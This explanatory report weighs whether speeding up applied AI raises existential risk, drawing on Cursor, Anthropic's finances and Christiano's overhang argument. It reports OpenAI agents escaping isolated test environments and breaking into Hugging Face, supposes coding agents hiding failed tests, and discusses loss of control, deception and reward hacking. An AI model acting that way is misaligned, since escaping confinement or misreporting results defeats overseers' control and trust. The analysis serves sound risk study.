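# Does Speeding Up Applied AI Raise or Lower Existential Risk?

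## What the question asks

An open question in AI safety and AI governance is whether faster use of artificial intelligence makes human extinction, or a comparable disaster, more or less likely. Companies can speed AI up by training stronger general models, or by getting more work out of existing models by building products on them, connecting them to tools and fitting them into offices, laboratories and public services. Putting existing models to work can raise the risk, because it brings in money for stronger models and makes people reliant on systems they might one day need to switch off. It can also lower the risk, because it puts models into daily use while they are still weak enough for people to find and correct their faults. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described this trade-off early on in a 2023 post.

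### The case of Cursor

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A programmer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a result. The company has long paid larger developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their models. Its annual revenue rose from $100 million at the start of 2025 to more than $2 billion, according to Forbes figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*.

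Part of that money went to OpenAI. In early 2026 Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers, and in the spring OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it. Both claims come from unnamed people who spoke to *Wired*, as reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI's total annualised revenue was above $40 billion, so Cursor provided perhaps 2.5% of it. OpenAI trains some of the strongest models in the world, and revenue from a customer of that size helps pay for training the next one.

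The same product could also lower risk. Programmers watch the agent work on real code, so if it hid a failed test or deleted the wrong files, it would do so in front of someone who could report it. Laboratory tests may miss such behavior. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that scores on public benchmarks often correlate only loosely with a model's usefulness in practice. That remark concerns usefulness rather than danger, but the same tests would also miss a hazard that appears only in real work.

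Another part of the question is who can stop it. In August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor. On August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the cut-off date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. A supplier that can withdraw a model from a customer it distrusts has a real form of control. But OpenAI chose the longest notice its contract provided for, 76 days, so that developers could keep access for as long as possible. By then Cursor also had its own model, which no supplier could withdraw because Cursor had trained it from one that anyone can download.

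### Applied and frontier capabilities

Applied AI capabilities are what people can get done with existing models through products, agent software, tuning for a particular field and integration into work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. A hospital that connects a model to its patient records and decides who checks the output gains applied capability without advancing the frontier. The frontier advances when a developer trains a stronger model, even if nobody has yet built a product on it. There can be an overhang between the two, meaning capability that existing models or hardware could deliver but nobody has yet obtained from them.

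The line blurs in at least three places, and Cursor sits on most of them.

Agent training is the most technical of these. Cursor's researchers built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it further on a large body of text that was mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each task several times and training shifted it towards the attempts that scored well. This took place in the same software that Cursor's customers use, on tasks meant to resemble theirs. The team reports scores of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests of programming skill, and judged these comparable to the best systems in March 2026.

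Cursor's team found that training Composer 2 improved both its average attempt and the share of problems that at least one of many attempts solves. If tuning only drew out what the base model could already do, the average would improve but that share would stay flat. By Cursor's account, then, the training widened the set of problems the model could solve at all. This suggests that tuning for a field can include creating new capability, though it is one company's measurement of its own model, in programming alone. Composer 2 is still an applied system by the definition above, since it specialises a general model that another developer trained.

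Some definitions also blur the line between applied AI and frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts agents, and robots that run on frontier models, as frontier AI themselves, and draws the boundary according to a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. This makes sense for a regulator, because a weaker model with access to a payment system can do more damage than a stronger one without it. But using that definition here would obscure the point in dispute, which is whether work on applications changes the pace of work on models. This report therefore keeps the two terms separate.

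The hardest cases are tools that speed up AI research. The Decoder lists Meta, which trains large models, and Nvidia, which designs the chips for them, among Cursor's large customers. A coding agent that saves their engineers time can bring the next model closer even if the user pays the developer nothing and the developer pays the user nothing. Some developers want this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing as a plan centred on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Software that sorts invoices doesn't speed up frontier development in a comparable way. An applied firm can also join a frontier developer. According to the newsletter article *Access Revoked*, Cursor's engineers now use SpaceX's computing cluster and work on products under the name of Grok, xAI's model.

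### Existential risk and its forms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including an irreversible loss of control to AI. Critch and Krueger (2020) use a narrower definition in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They consider only extinction, arguing that it is relatively concrete and that nearly everyone agrees it matters. The broader definition suits a study of applied AI better because one way things could go wrong might leave everyone alive.

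The usual forms of existential risk from AI are loss of control, catastrophic misuse and gradual loss of human influence. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, and people cannot stop them. In catastrophic misuse, people use a capable system to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon with its help. In a gradual loss of influence, firms, governments and individuals hand over one decision after another to AI, each for sensible reasons, until people can no longer change the direction of their own society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses similar categories of misalignment, misuse and systemic risks, and counts concentration of power, value lock-in and human enfeeblement as systemic risks. These categories also cover a great deal of harm that is not existential, such as fraud committed with AI.

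Some forms of existential risk depend more on stronger models than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) ties systemic risks to the widespread deployment of models as well as to their capabilities. If that is right, people could gradually lose influence to models not much better than today's, provided they put those models in charge of enough. Applying AI faster would then add to the risk directly, regardless of its effect on frontier capabilities.

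Critch and Krueger held in 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk because both their capabilities and their scope of application were too limited. Frontier research loosens the limit on capability, and applied work loosens the limit on scope. Six years later, both limits look weaker. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI's agents have escaped test environments that were supposed to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Neither fact establishes that current models could end or cripple civilisation, but the claim that systems in use pose no existential risk now needs a new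 argument.

### Counterfactual acceleration

Acceleration means making something happen sooner than it otherwise would have. The comparison is with what others would have done anyway, not with a world in which the product never appears. Suppose a firm launches an agent in March and a rival would have launched an equally good one in April. The firm has accelerated that capability by one month, however many people go on to use its product.

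OpenAI's break with Cursor suggests how easily one actor can replace another. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that his company would keep increasing the computing power behind its own models in Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, although an OpenAI product head objected that volume of use does not measure revenue or value. So the withdrawal probably has little effect on what programmers can get done, but it may have more effect on where their money goes. Money that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still supports frontier development, so the effect on risk depends on how differently the two companies use it.

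Being replaceable excuses a firm only up to a point. If twenty firms each have a rival one month behind, no single firm speeds up the technology by much, but a rule binding all twenty could shift its arrival by years. The answer for a single start-up may therefore be quite different from the answer for a government that subsidises adoption across an economy. An early launch can also push a competitor to spend more or test less, and the total acceleration is then greater than the firm's own head start. Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to extinction.

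Speeding up applications by a month also does not speed up frontier development by the same amount. The effect depends on how much of the extra revenue funds the training of new models, and on whether a lack of money was limiting that training.

### An accounting in three parts

For any particular action, the change in existential risk is a sum:

*change in risk = arrival + preparedness + control*

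Arrival is the part of the effect on risk that comes from dangerous models existing sooner or later than they otherwise would, with everything else on its old schedule. Laws, security measures and safety research take calendar time, so if a model comes six months early, society has had six months less to develop them. Preparedness is the part that comes from society being more or less ready at any given date because of what it has learned from using AI. The lost six months count only under arrival, since including them under preparedness too would double-count them. Control covers how hard it is to stop or correct the models once they exist.

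Wider use of AI could leave people better or worse prepared for its risks. Older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, and AI might do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough: some harms could be irreversible, which would prevent further learning, and a capable system might conceal what it can do. Critch and Krueger add that a safety technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. In that case, experience with weak models would leave people less prepared than if they had been aware of their ignorance.

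Control, too, can get better or worse with use. Operators who have practised switching a system off will do it faster, but they will also have more to lose. In the summer of 2026 the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone, according to Jan Karstens of the software firm Avantra. Teams that had planned for such a loss barely noticed, he said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), while "everyone else had to scramble". The models were switched off, but the authorities might not give the same order once hospitals and banks depended on them. If humans lose influence gradually, the risk depends almost entirely on control, since there may be no dangerous new model whose arrival anyone could date.

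The effects of faster application enter the sum as follows.

| Effect | Part it feeds | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Funding effect | Arrival | Revenue and demand from applications pay for stronger models |
| Faster AI research | Arrival | Coding agents save time at the companies that train models |
| Competition for chips | Arrival | Computing power that serves customers is not available for research, which can delay new models |
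| Smaller overhang | Arrival and preparedness | Existing models deliver more now, which leaves less for a sudden jump later |
| Early-warning effect | Preparedness, and control if warnings lead to rules | Use reveals dangers while models are still weak enough to correct |
| Dependence effect | Control, and preparedness where people lose skills | People, firms and states come to rely on systems they might need to stop |

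Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the risk without the action is 10%. The action brings a dangerous model forward by two months, which adds 0.4 percentage points. Lessons from use subtract 0.6 and greater reliance adds 0.3, so the total rises by 0.1. If the lessons had subtracted 0.8, the total would have fallen by 0.1. Nobody can measure any of these quantities to within 0.2 percentage points, and for many actions even whether the total rises or falls will be a matter of judgement.

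The parts also interact. Adding them up gives the right total only if each is measured from the situation the previous one left behind, so the size of each depends on the order. For example, a warning lowers risk to the extent that somebody can still act on it. Discovering a dangerous behaviour therefore lowers risk much more in a society that can withdraw the model within a week than in one that relies on the model to run its payrolls and power stations.

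## How product revenue pays for stronger models

Revenue from applications can speed up the development of stronger models in two ways. A developer can spend what customers pay, minus the cost of serving them, on research. It can also use its growing sales to persuade investors and lenders to fund computing power years ahead, which raises much larger sums. Outsiders can follow both in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before offering shares to the public. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for July to September.

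### From customer payments to research compute

Anthropic sells subscriptions but earns 83% of its revenue from usage charges, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). It bills usage by the token, a small piece of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. An agent doing an afternoon's programming uses far more tokens than a model writing one line of code, so better applications can raise Anthropic's income even if it signs no new customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's "net revenue retention" was about 900% in September, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also released stronger models during that year, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of applications.

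In 2025 Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion. Sales covered just over a third of its running costs, and outside money covered the rest. In the first half of 2026 revenue reached $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, and nearly matched costs. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but most of it reflects an accounting rule. When Anthropic's valuation rises, so does the value of the loans that investors can swap for its shares, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains.

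Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separates the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Its figures for free access and research are estimates, because Anthropic runs its computing power as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

| Item | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
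| Compute for serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for free access (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |
| Share left after partner fees and marketing as well | 2% | 66% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had roughly $20 million left from its customers' payments to put towards $1.2 billion of research compute, so investors paid for nearly all of the research. A year later it had about $10.8 billion left, nearly twice its estimated spending on research compute. After salaries and other costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million. By then, customers' payments could fund research at its existing scale.

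More sales do not always leave more for research. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), which implies about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Of that, $5.0 billion went on capacity rented at short notice, at a much higher price than Anthropic pays under long contracts. Third-quarter revenue rose by almost half to $17.0 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. A $2.0 billion charge for its donation programme also contributed to the loss. Revenue per dollar of compute had climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the new figures imply that it then fell to about $1.72.

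Research compute also covers more than training new models. Anthropic's figure includes the computing power it uses to run Claude, its own model, for its staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that final training runs took a minority of research compute spending at three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of any extra research spending therefore probably goes to experiments and trial runs, which may speed up the next model by a different amount than a larger training run would.

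OpenAI's sales covered about 38% of its costs in 2025, close to Anthropic's 36%. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The writer Ed Zitron reported these figures and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI then committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly four times its 2025 revenue, so it was relying on large new sales, new investment or both.

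### Money raised against future sales

Developers have to order hardware before they earn the revenue to pay for it, because data centres take time to build. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It signs contracts that promise years of payments, and whoever builds the data centre or buys the chips can borrow against those promises.

Anthropic's October prospectus showed $417 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments made since the end of 2025. The November amendment put all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September, at $895.4 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because the contracts set no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). At its third-quarter pace,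 Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion of revenue a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

One of its financing deals, called Big Sky, shows how lenders come in:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows about $35 billion.
2. It uses the money to buy chips that Google designed for AI.
3. It rents the chips to Anthropic, and the rent repays the lenders.
4. Broadcom, a chipmaker that gains from the sale, guarantees $29 billion of the debt in case the rent stops.

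In October Broadcom announced a similar deal worth $63 billion. Epoch AI concludes from such deals that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders appear willing to fund the hardware if an established supplier takes on part of the risk.

Several suppliers also own part of Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google about $121 billion for computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. About half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its investors, and about 9% of its revenue came from Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank.

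Critics call these arrangements circular deals. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and receives $10 billion back in rent, it has in effect swapped computing power for shares. The developer gets hardware it can use to train a model. But the deal is little evidence of what outside customers want, and the cloud company still records the rent as sales. Part of the money for frontier compute therefore comes from suppliers who want to sell chips and own a share of the developer. Product revenue affects their decisions only indirectly, by making it more likely that somebody will eventually pay the rent.

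Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, selling shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic was to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, then slipped to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

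Those two sales brought in about $105 billion, more than five times what Anthropic had spent on compute in the previous nine months. Before the sales, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Investors' money now does more to convince suppliers that Anthropic can honour contracts running into the 2030s than to pay this year's bills.

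### How much earlier stronger models arrive

A simple calculation turns extra money into time. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold every year. A developer that has 10% more of it than expected reaches any given scale sooner, by the length of time that normal growth would take to add 10%:

*time gained = ln(1 + extra compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)*

*ln(1.1) / ln(5) = 0.059 years, or about 22 days*

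This gives the effect of 10% more compute. Ten percent more revenue will usually buy less than that, because some of the money goes to serving customers, partner fees and salaries. If it buys only 5% more compute, the gain is about 11 days. The table shows how the gain depends on the growth rate.

| Extra compute | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
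| 2.5% | 6 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 5% | 11 days | 13 days | 26 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 25 days | 50 days |
| 50% | 92 days | 107 days | 214 days |

Fivefold growth is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The same extra compute gains more time when growth is slow, because everyone else takes longer to catch up. If frontier spending levelled off, each additional dollar from applications would therefore move the date more than it does now.

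Cursor, a single customer, provides about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue. Even if that revenue bought 2.5% more compute, OpenAI would reach a given training scale less than six days sooner, or less than three days sooner if half the effect were lost. In the earlier hypothetical example, a two-month advance added 0.4 percentage points of existential risk. At that invented rate, an 11-day advance would add about 0.07 percentage points and a three-day advance about 0.02.

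The result is quite different if sales change how fast spending grows. Suppose strong product revenue lets developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, while weak revenue would limit them to fourfold. Training runs 125 times as large as today's would arrive in three years with strong revenue and nearly six months later with weak revenue. A single start-up can't have this effect, but the success or failure of AI applications as a whole might, because it affects what investors and lenders expect from every developer.

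The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer, most immediately a shortage of chips. If factories can make only so many this year, a developer with more money can outbid its rivals, but the total doesn't grow until manufacturers add capacity. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that some of its extra money went to higher prices for scarce hardware. Outbidding could still speed up or delay frontier models, depending on whether the chips went to a stronger or weaker developer.

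Better algorithms further complicate the calculation because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If they cut the amount needed to a third each year while compute grew fivefold, the combined growth would be fifteenfold, and 10% more compute would gain only about 13 days. But developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require research compute. They also use their own products in this work. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in the amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If that happens, money spent on research could gain more time than the table shows.

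Revenue also takes time to become compute, because a sale made today mostly influences contracts for hardware that will arrive in a year or more. And the calculation estimates when training will reach a given scale, not when a danger will appear. A larger model may be no more dangerous than the one before it, or a dangerous ability may appear without any increase in scale.

### Whether today's sales matter to investors

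If investors are betting on future AI, they might fund frontier models regardless of how much current products earn. The funding effect would then be close to zero, because slowing applied AI would not reduce the money for research.

The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives this view some support. Sales covered less than 40% of their costs in 2025, and investors kept supplying the difference. Anthropic opened on the Nasdaq at a valuation of $2 trillion, about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors wouldn't pay that for the present business alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI, so it is openly asking buyers of its shares to bet on future systems. Some may also have bought because they didn't want to miss the first listing of a frontier developer, as one analyst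 told The Korea Times.

However, investors who bet on a company's future still need some way to judge it, and sales are among the few hard numbers they have. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose steeply once its revenue did, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. In May it agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. By October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Epoch AI attributes Anthropic's search for more compute to rapidly growing demand for its models.

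A shareholder may accept a small chance of an enormous gain, but a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, so it cares mainly about whether the borrower can pay. That should make current revenue more important to lenders than to shareholders. In the chip deals, however, lenders can also rely on a guarantee from Broadcom, a profitable company, and that may matter more to them than Anthropic's sales.

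Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% in October, when its third-quarter revenue became known. He adds that traders already knew the company had been doing poorly, so the small fall understates how much they care about sales. An investment manager quoted by Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, expects sales to matter more from now on. He thinks the market may be moving from a period of "investment in compute at any cost" to one in which value is measured by results.

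Much of this evidence has the same weakness. A better model attracts both customers and investors, so sales and investment would rise together even if neither caused the other. Showing that sales drive investment would require a case in which revenue jumped because of better applications while the models stayed the same, and Anthropic's accounts don't include one.

A firmer reason to think that sales matter at the present scale is that Anthropic owes far more than it can cover by selling shares. With the proceeds of its share sales, it has perhaps $237 billion available, but it owes $447.5 billion under its contracts by the end of 2030, before salaries and other expenses. Even a record listing leaves it about $210 billion short, and the obvious way to get that much is to earn it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company needs annual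 revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments. Investors could fund a developer with almost no sales when its research compute cost about a billion dollars in half a year, but they would find that much harder at a hundred billion a year.

This argument applies less to Google, which trains its own frontier models and has large profits from other businesses. If AI products sold poorly everywhere, Google could keep funding research longer than Anthropic or OpenAI could. How fast frontier models improved would then depend on whether Google still saw a reason to hurry without those two competitors close behind.

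Product revenue seems to pay for stronger models, both directly and through the financing it attracts, but 10% more revenue probably brings well under 10% more compute. The 5% in the worked example is a guess of about the right size.

### What could weaken the loop

Sales, investment and better models reinforce one another only while customers spend more each year. Several developments in 2026 put that in doubt.

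Prices are falling. An article in the magazine Persuasion says developers began offering discounts of up to 75% over the summer, and warns of a price war that would make profits difficult or impossible. It also claims that AI companies lose money on virtually all their users. Anthropic's prospectus contradicts this for its own business, reporting that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs. Anthropic also says its September models cut the cost of customers' work by 25% to 40%, through both greater efficiency and lower prices, while preserving its margins.

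A lower price can increase total spending if customers respond by using much more. In July, the average price per token on Vercel, a platform for web developers, fell by 13.6%, while customers used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. But the market was growing anyway, and one month of data from one platform doesn't show that the price cuts caused the rise in spending.

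Growth is also slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Monthly growth fell further, from 88% in February to 4% in September, The Irish Times reports. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* points out that five customers provide about a quarter of revenue, and that many customers have no long contract and can cut their spending at any time. Two large customers, Microsoft and Meta, have already reduced their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter and notes claims that usage is usually weak in summer, but one slow quarter is too little evidence to tell whether the slowdown will last.

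Open-weight models could separate application from frontier funding more thoroughly than either of these. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it without paying the company that trained it. They now account for more than a third of the tokens that businesses use, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a September survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion (2026). The companies expected that share to reach 41% within a year. Open-weight models' share of spending is presumably smaller, because they are cheaper.

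A hospital that builds its tools on an open-weight model gains the same kind of applied capability as one that uses Claude, but pays no usage fees to Anthropic or OpenAI. It still pays for computing power, often from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which also build models, so its choice weakens the funding effect without removing it. As open-weight use grows, adoption figures become a less reliable guide to frontier funding, because businesses could use far more AI next year while paying frontier developers little more than they do now.

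Even if its revenue falls short, Anthropic must pay most of its suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is the SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast in early 2026 that a company will go bankrupt if it buys computing power for tenfold annual growth and then grows only fivefold. He said misjudging the timing by a single year could be enough to bankrupt it.

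Anthropic does not appear close to a crash. If its revenue covered all its other costs but none of its commitments, and the payments due after the first year were spread evenly up to 2030, its money in hand would last until about early 2029. Until then, disappointing sales might not reduce research at all, because Anthropic would already have paid for the computing power that customers didn't want and could use it for training. Revenue growth thus raises research compute through new contracts, but a fall in revenue takes years to lower it. Slowing the application of AI would do little to delay models that run on hardware already under contract, and would mainly affect the contracts that developers sign next.

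If the money did run out, the damage would extend well beyond one company. Bloomberg Opinion projects that OpenAI and Anthropic together will spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through 2030, and Persuasion reports $570 billion of new debt for AI companies this year, much of it based on the same expectations. Lenders who lost money on one developer would probably refuse the next, and frontier training could slow sharply for a time. But the chips would still exist, and their owners would have to rent them out for whatever they could get. After the dot-com crash, telecoms companies were left with fibre-optic cable that took years to put to use. AI chips last about five years at most, so a long slump would waste many of them. In a short slump, though, a company with cash from other businesses could train a very large model cheaply.

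## Whether earlier application leaves less room for sudden jumps

Faster application helps pay for stronger models, but according to the overhang argument, it might also slow later progress by using up easy improvements early. Suppose developers keep training larger models while hardly anyone works on the software that turns a model into an agent. Each new model then has unused abilities. When somebody spends a modest sum on good agent software, AI systems could within months gain abilities that people had expected to take years. If developers had built agents all along, the same abilities would have appeared gradually, and society would have had time to adjust.

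Christiano applied this argument to language models in his 2023 post. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models. He reasoned that if they invested only millions in agents, small additional sums could greatly improve what AI systems did. He wrote the post mainly to defend publishing information about what models can do, but he also estimated how much time early work on agents would give back.

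### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano guessed that if work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day today, it slows later progress by about half a day, because some of the easy improvements will already have been made when investment in agents rises. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days.

For example, suppose useful agents would have appeared on day 100 and dangerous models on day 1,000. The extra work brings useful agents a day earlier, on day 99. Progress after that is slightly slower, so dangerous models arrive on day 999.5. People lose one day before useful agents appear, but they gain half a day to study those agents before dangerous models arrive, for a total of 900.5 days instead of 900.

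Christiano guessed that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more. By then researchers can study failures in systems that resemble the ones they worry about, and many more people work on the risks. Governments also respond mostly to what AI can already do. He thought that one extra day for policy in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

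Measured in present days, the net effect is:

*net = −1 + days returned × value of a later day*

| Days returned | Dangerous models arrive sooner by | Net if a later day is worth 1 | Net if worth 2 | Net if worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 days | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

His central guesses were that half a day would be returned and that a later day is worth two earlier ones, so the gain and the loss cancel exactly. He still described the trade as probably positive, presumably because he thought later time could be worth much more than double.

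Dangerous models arrive sooner in every row. The trade never adds time overall, so any benefit comes from moving time to a period when people can use it better. In the accounting of arrival, preparedness and control, the missing half-day counts under arrival, and what people learn from having useful agents for longer counts under preparedness.

Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would reduce risk on balance, partly because he considered them a safer kind of AI, but he called himself ambivalent. He strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. Other researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so he expected a safety-minded person to achieve little by joining them.

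### What could change the sign

Early success might attract investment faster than it uses up easy improvements. The funding effect of product sales is one example. If the new investment makes dangerous models arrive 0.2 days sooner for every day of acceleration, 0.3 days come back instead of 0.5, and the net effect at Christiano's value for later time is −0.4. If it makes them arrive 0.5 days sooner, no time comes back.

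Christiano rejected this objection because he believed that both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed the other way, although he did not set out the evidence. One reason is that physical limits eventually slow down even developers with plenty of money. A developer that buys up all the AI chips can train a bigger model next year, but the next increase requires chipmakers to produce more, and the one after that requires new factories. He also imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, using more but worse computers. He thought the risk would then have been lower, because further progress would have needed enormous spending, which governments could have regulated more easily.

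He acknowledged that the returned time could be negative for some kinds of progress. The average across all kinds must be zero, because speeding everything up by one day brings the future exactly one day closer. He expected work on software to return more than that, especially in neglected fields, and improvements in computing hardware to return much less. So the argument can't justify acceleration in general, and it supports speeding up agents only to the extent that people are neglecting them.

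The value of later time is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If each day lost now returns half a day later, a later day must be worth more than two present days for the trade to reduce risk, or more than five if only a fifth of a day returns. Christiano considered whether nearly all useful policy work comes from a small group of altruists who would do it anyway, in which case a later day would be worth little more than a present one. He found this implausible because policy research had grown and improved as AI became more capable. A later day could still be wasted if companies spent it racing one another.

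Overhangs also do harm only if somebody exploits them quickly. A society that noticed one could try to exploit it slowly, or use it to get more from existing models and put off training stronger ones. Christiano thought that if the models of 2023 could already transform the world with the right agent design, it would be overwhelmingly important to notice this and slow progress beyond GPT-4. Restraint would be difficult with agent software, though, because thousands of small firms can write programs that call a model, whereas training a frontier model requires a large data centre.

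### Whether agents built from readable steps are safer

Christiano also favoured agents because he thought they might be safer than larger models with the same abilities. To fix a bug, for example, an agent might call a model once to write a plan in English, again to read the relevant file, and a third time to write the correction. Ordinary software passes text between the calls, so a supervisor can read the plan and stop the agent before it changes anything. If a developer instead trains one large model end to end, rewarding it only for the finished result, the model may find its own method, and a supervisor may have no plan to read.

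He gave several reasons to expect an advantage. The system would take steps that a human would approve of, so it would have little reason to pursue a measurable score at the expense of what people wanted. It could also reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models, which he considered less likely to be deceptive. He even thought that agents might become as useful as humans before any serious "reward hacking" appeared, which is when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how somebody measures success.

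One reader replied in the comments that agents would not develop this way. The reader argued that breaking tasks into readable parts hardly improved performance in 2023, and that developers would get better results by training agents end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments. Such agents would be hard to inspect, and the reader considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to performance. He also predicted that models trained this way would still reason in steps that people could follow, at least on the surface, and use tools made for humans.

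The commenter was largely right about the training. Cursor's training of Composer 2 is one example, and frontier developers now also train models to reason and use tools over long tasks. But Christiano was right that agents would still write plans, run ordinary programs and produce reasoning that people can often read.

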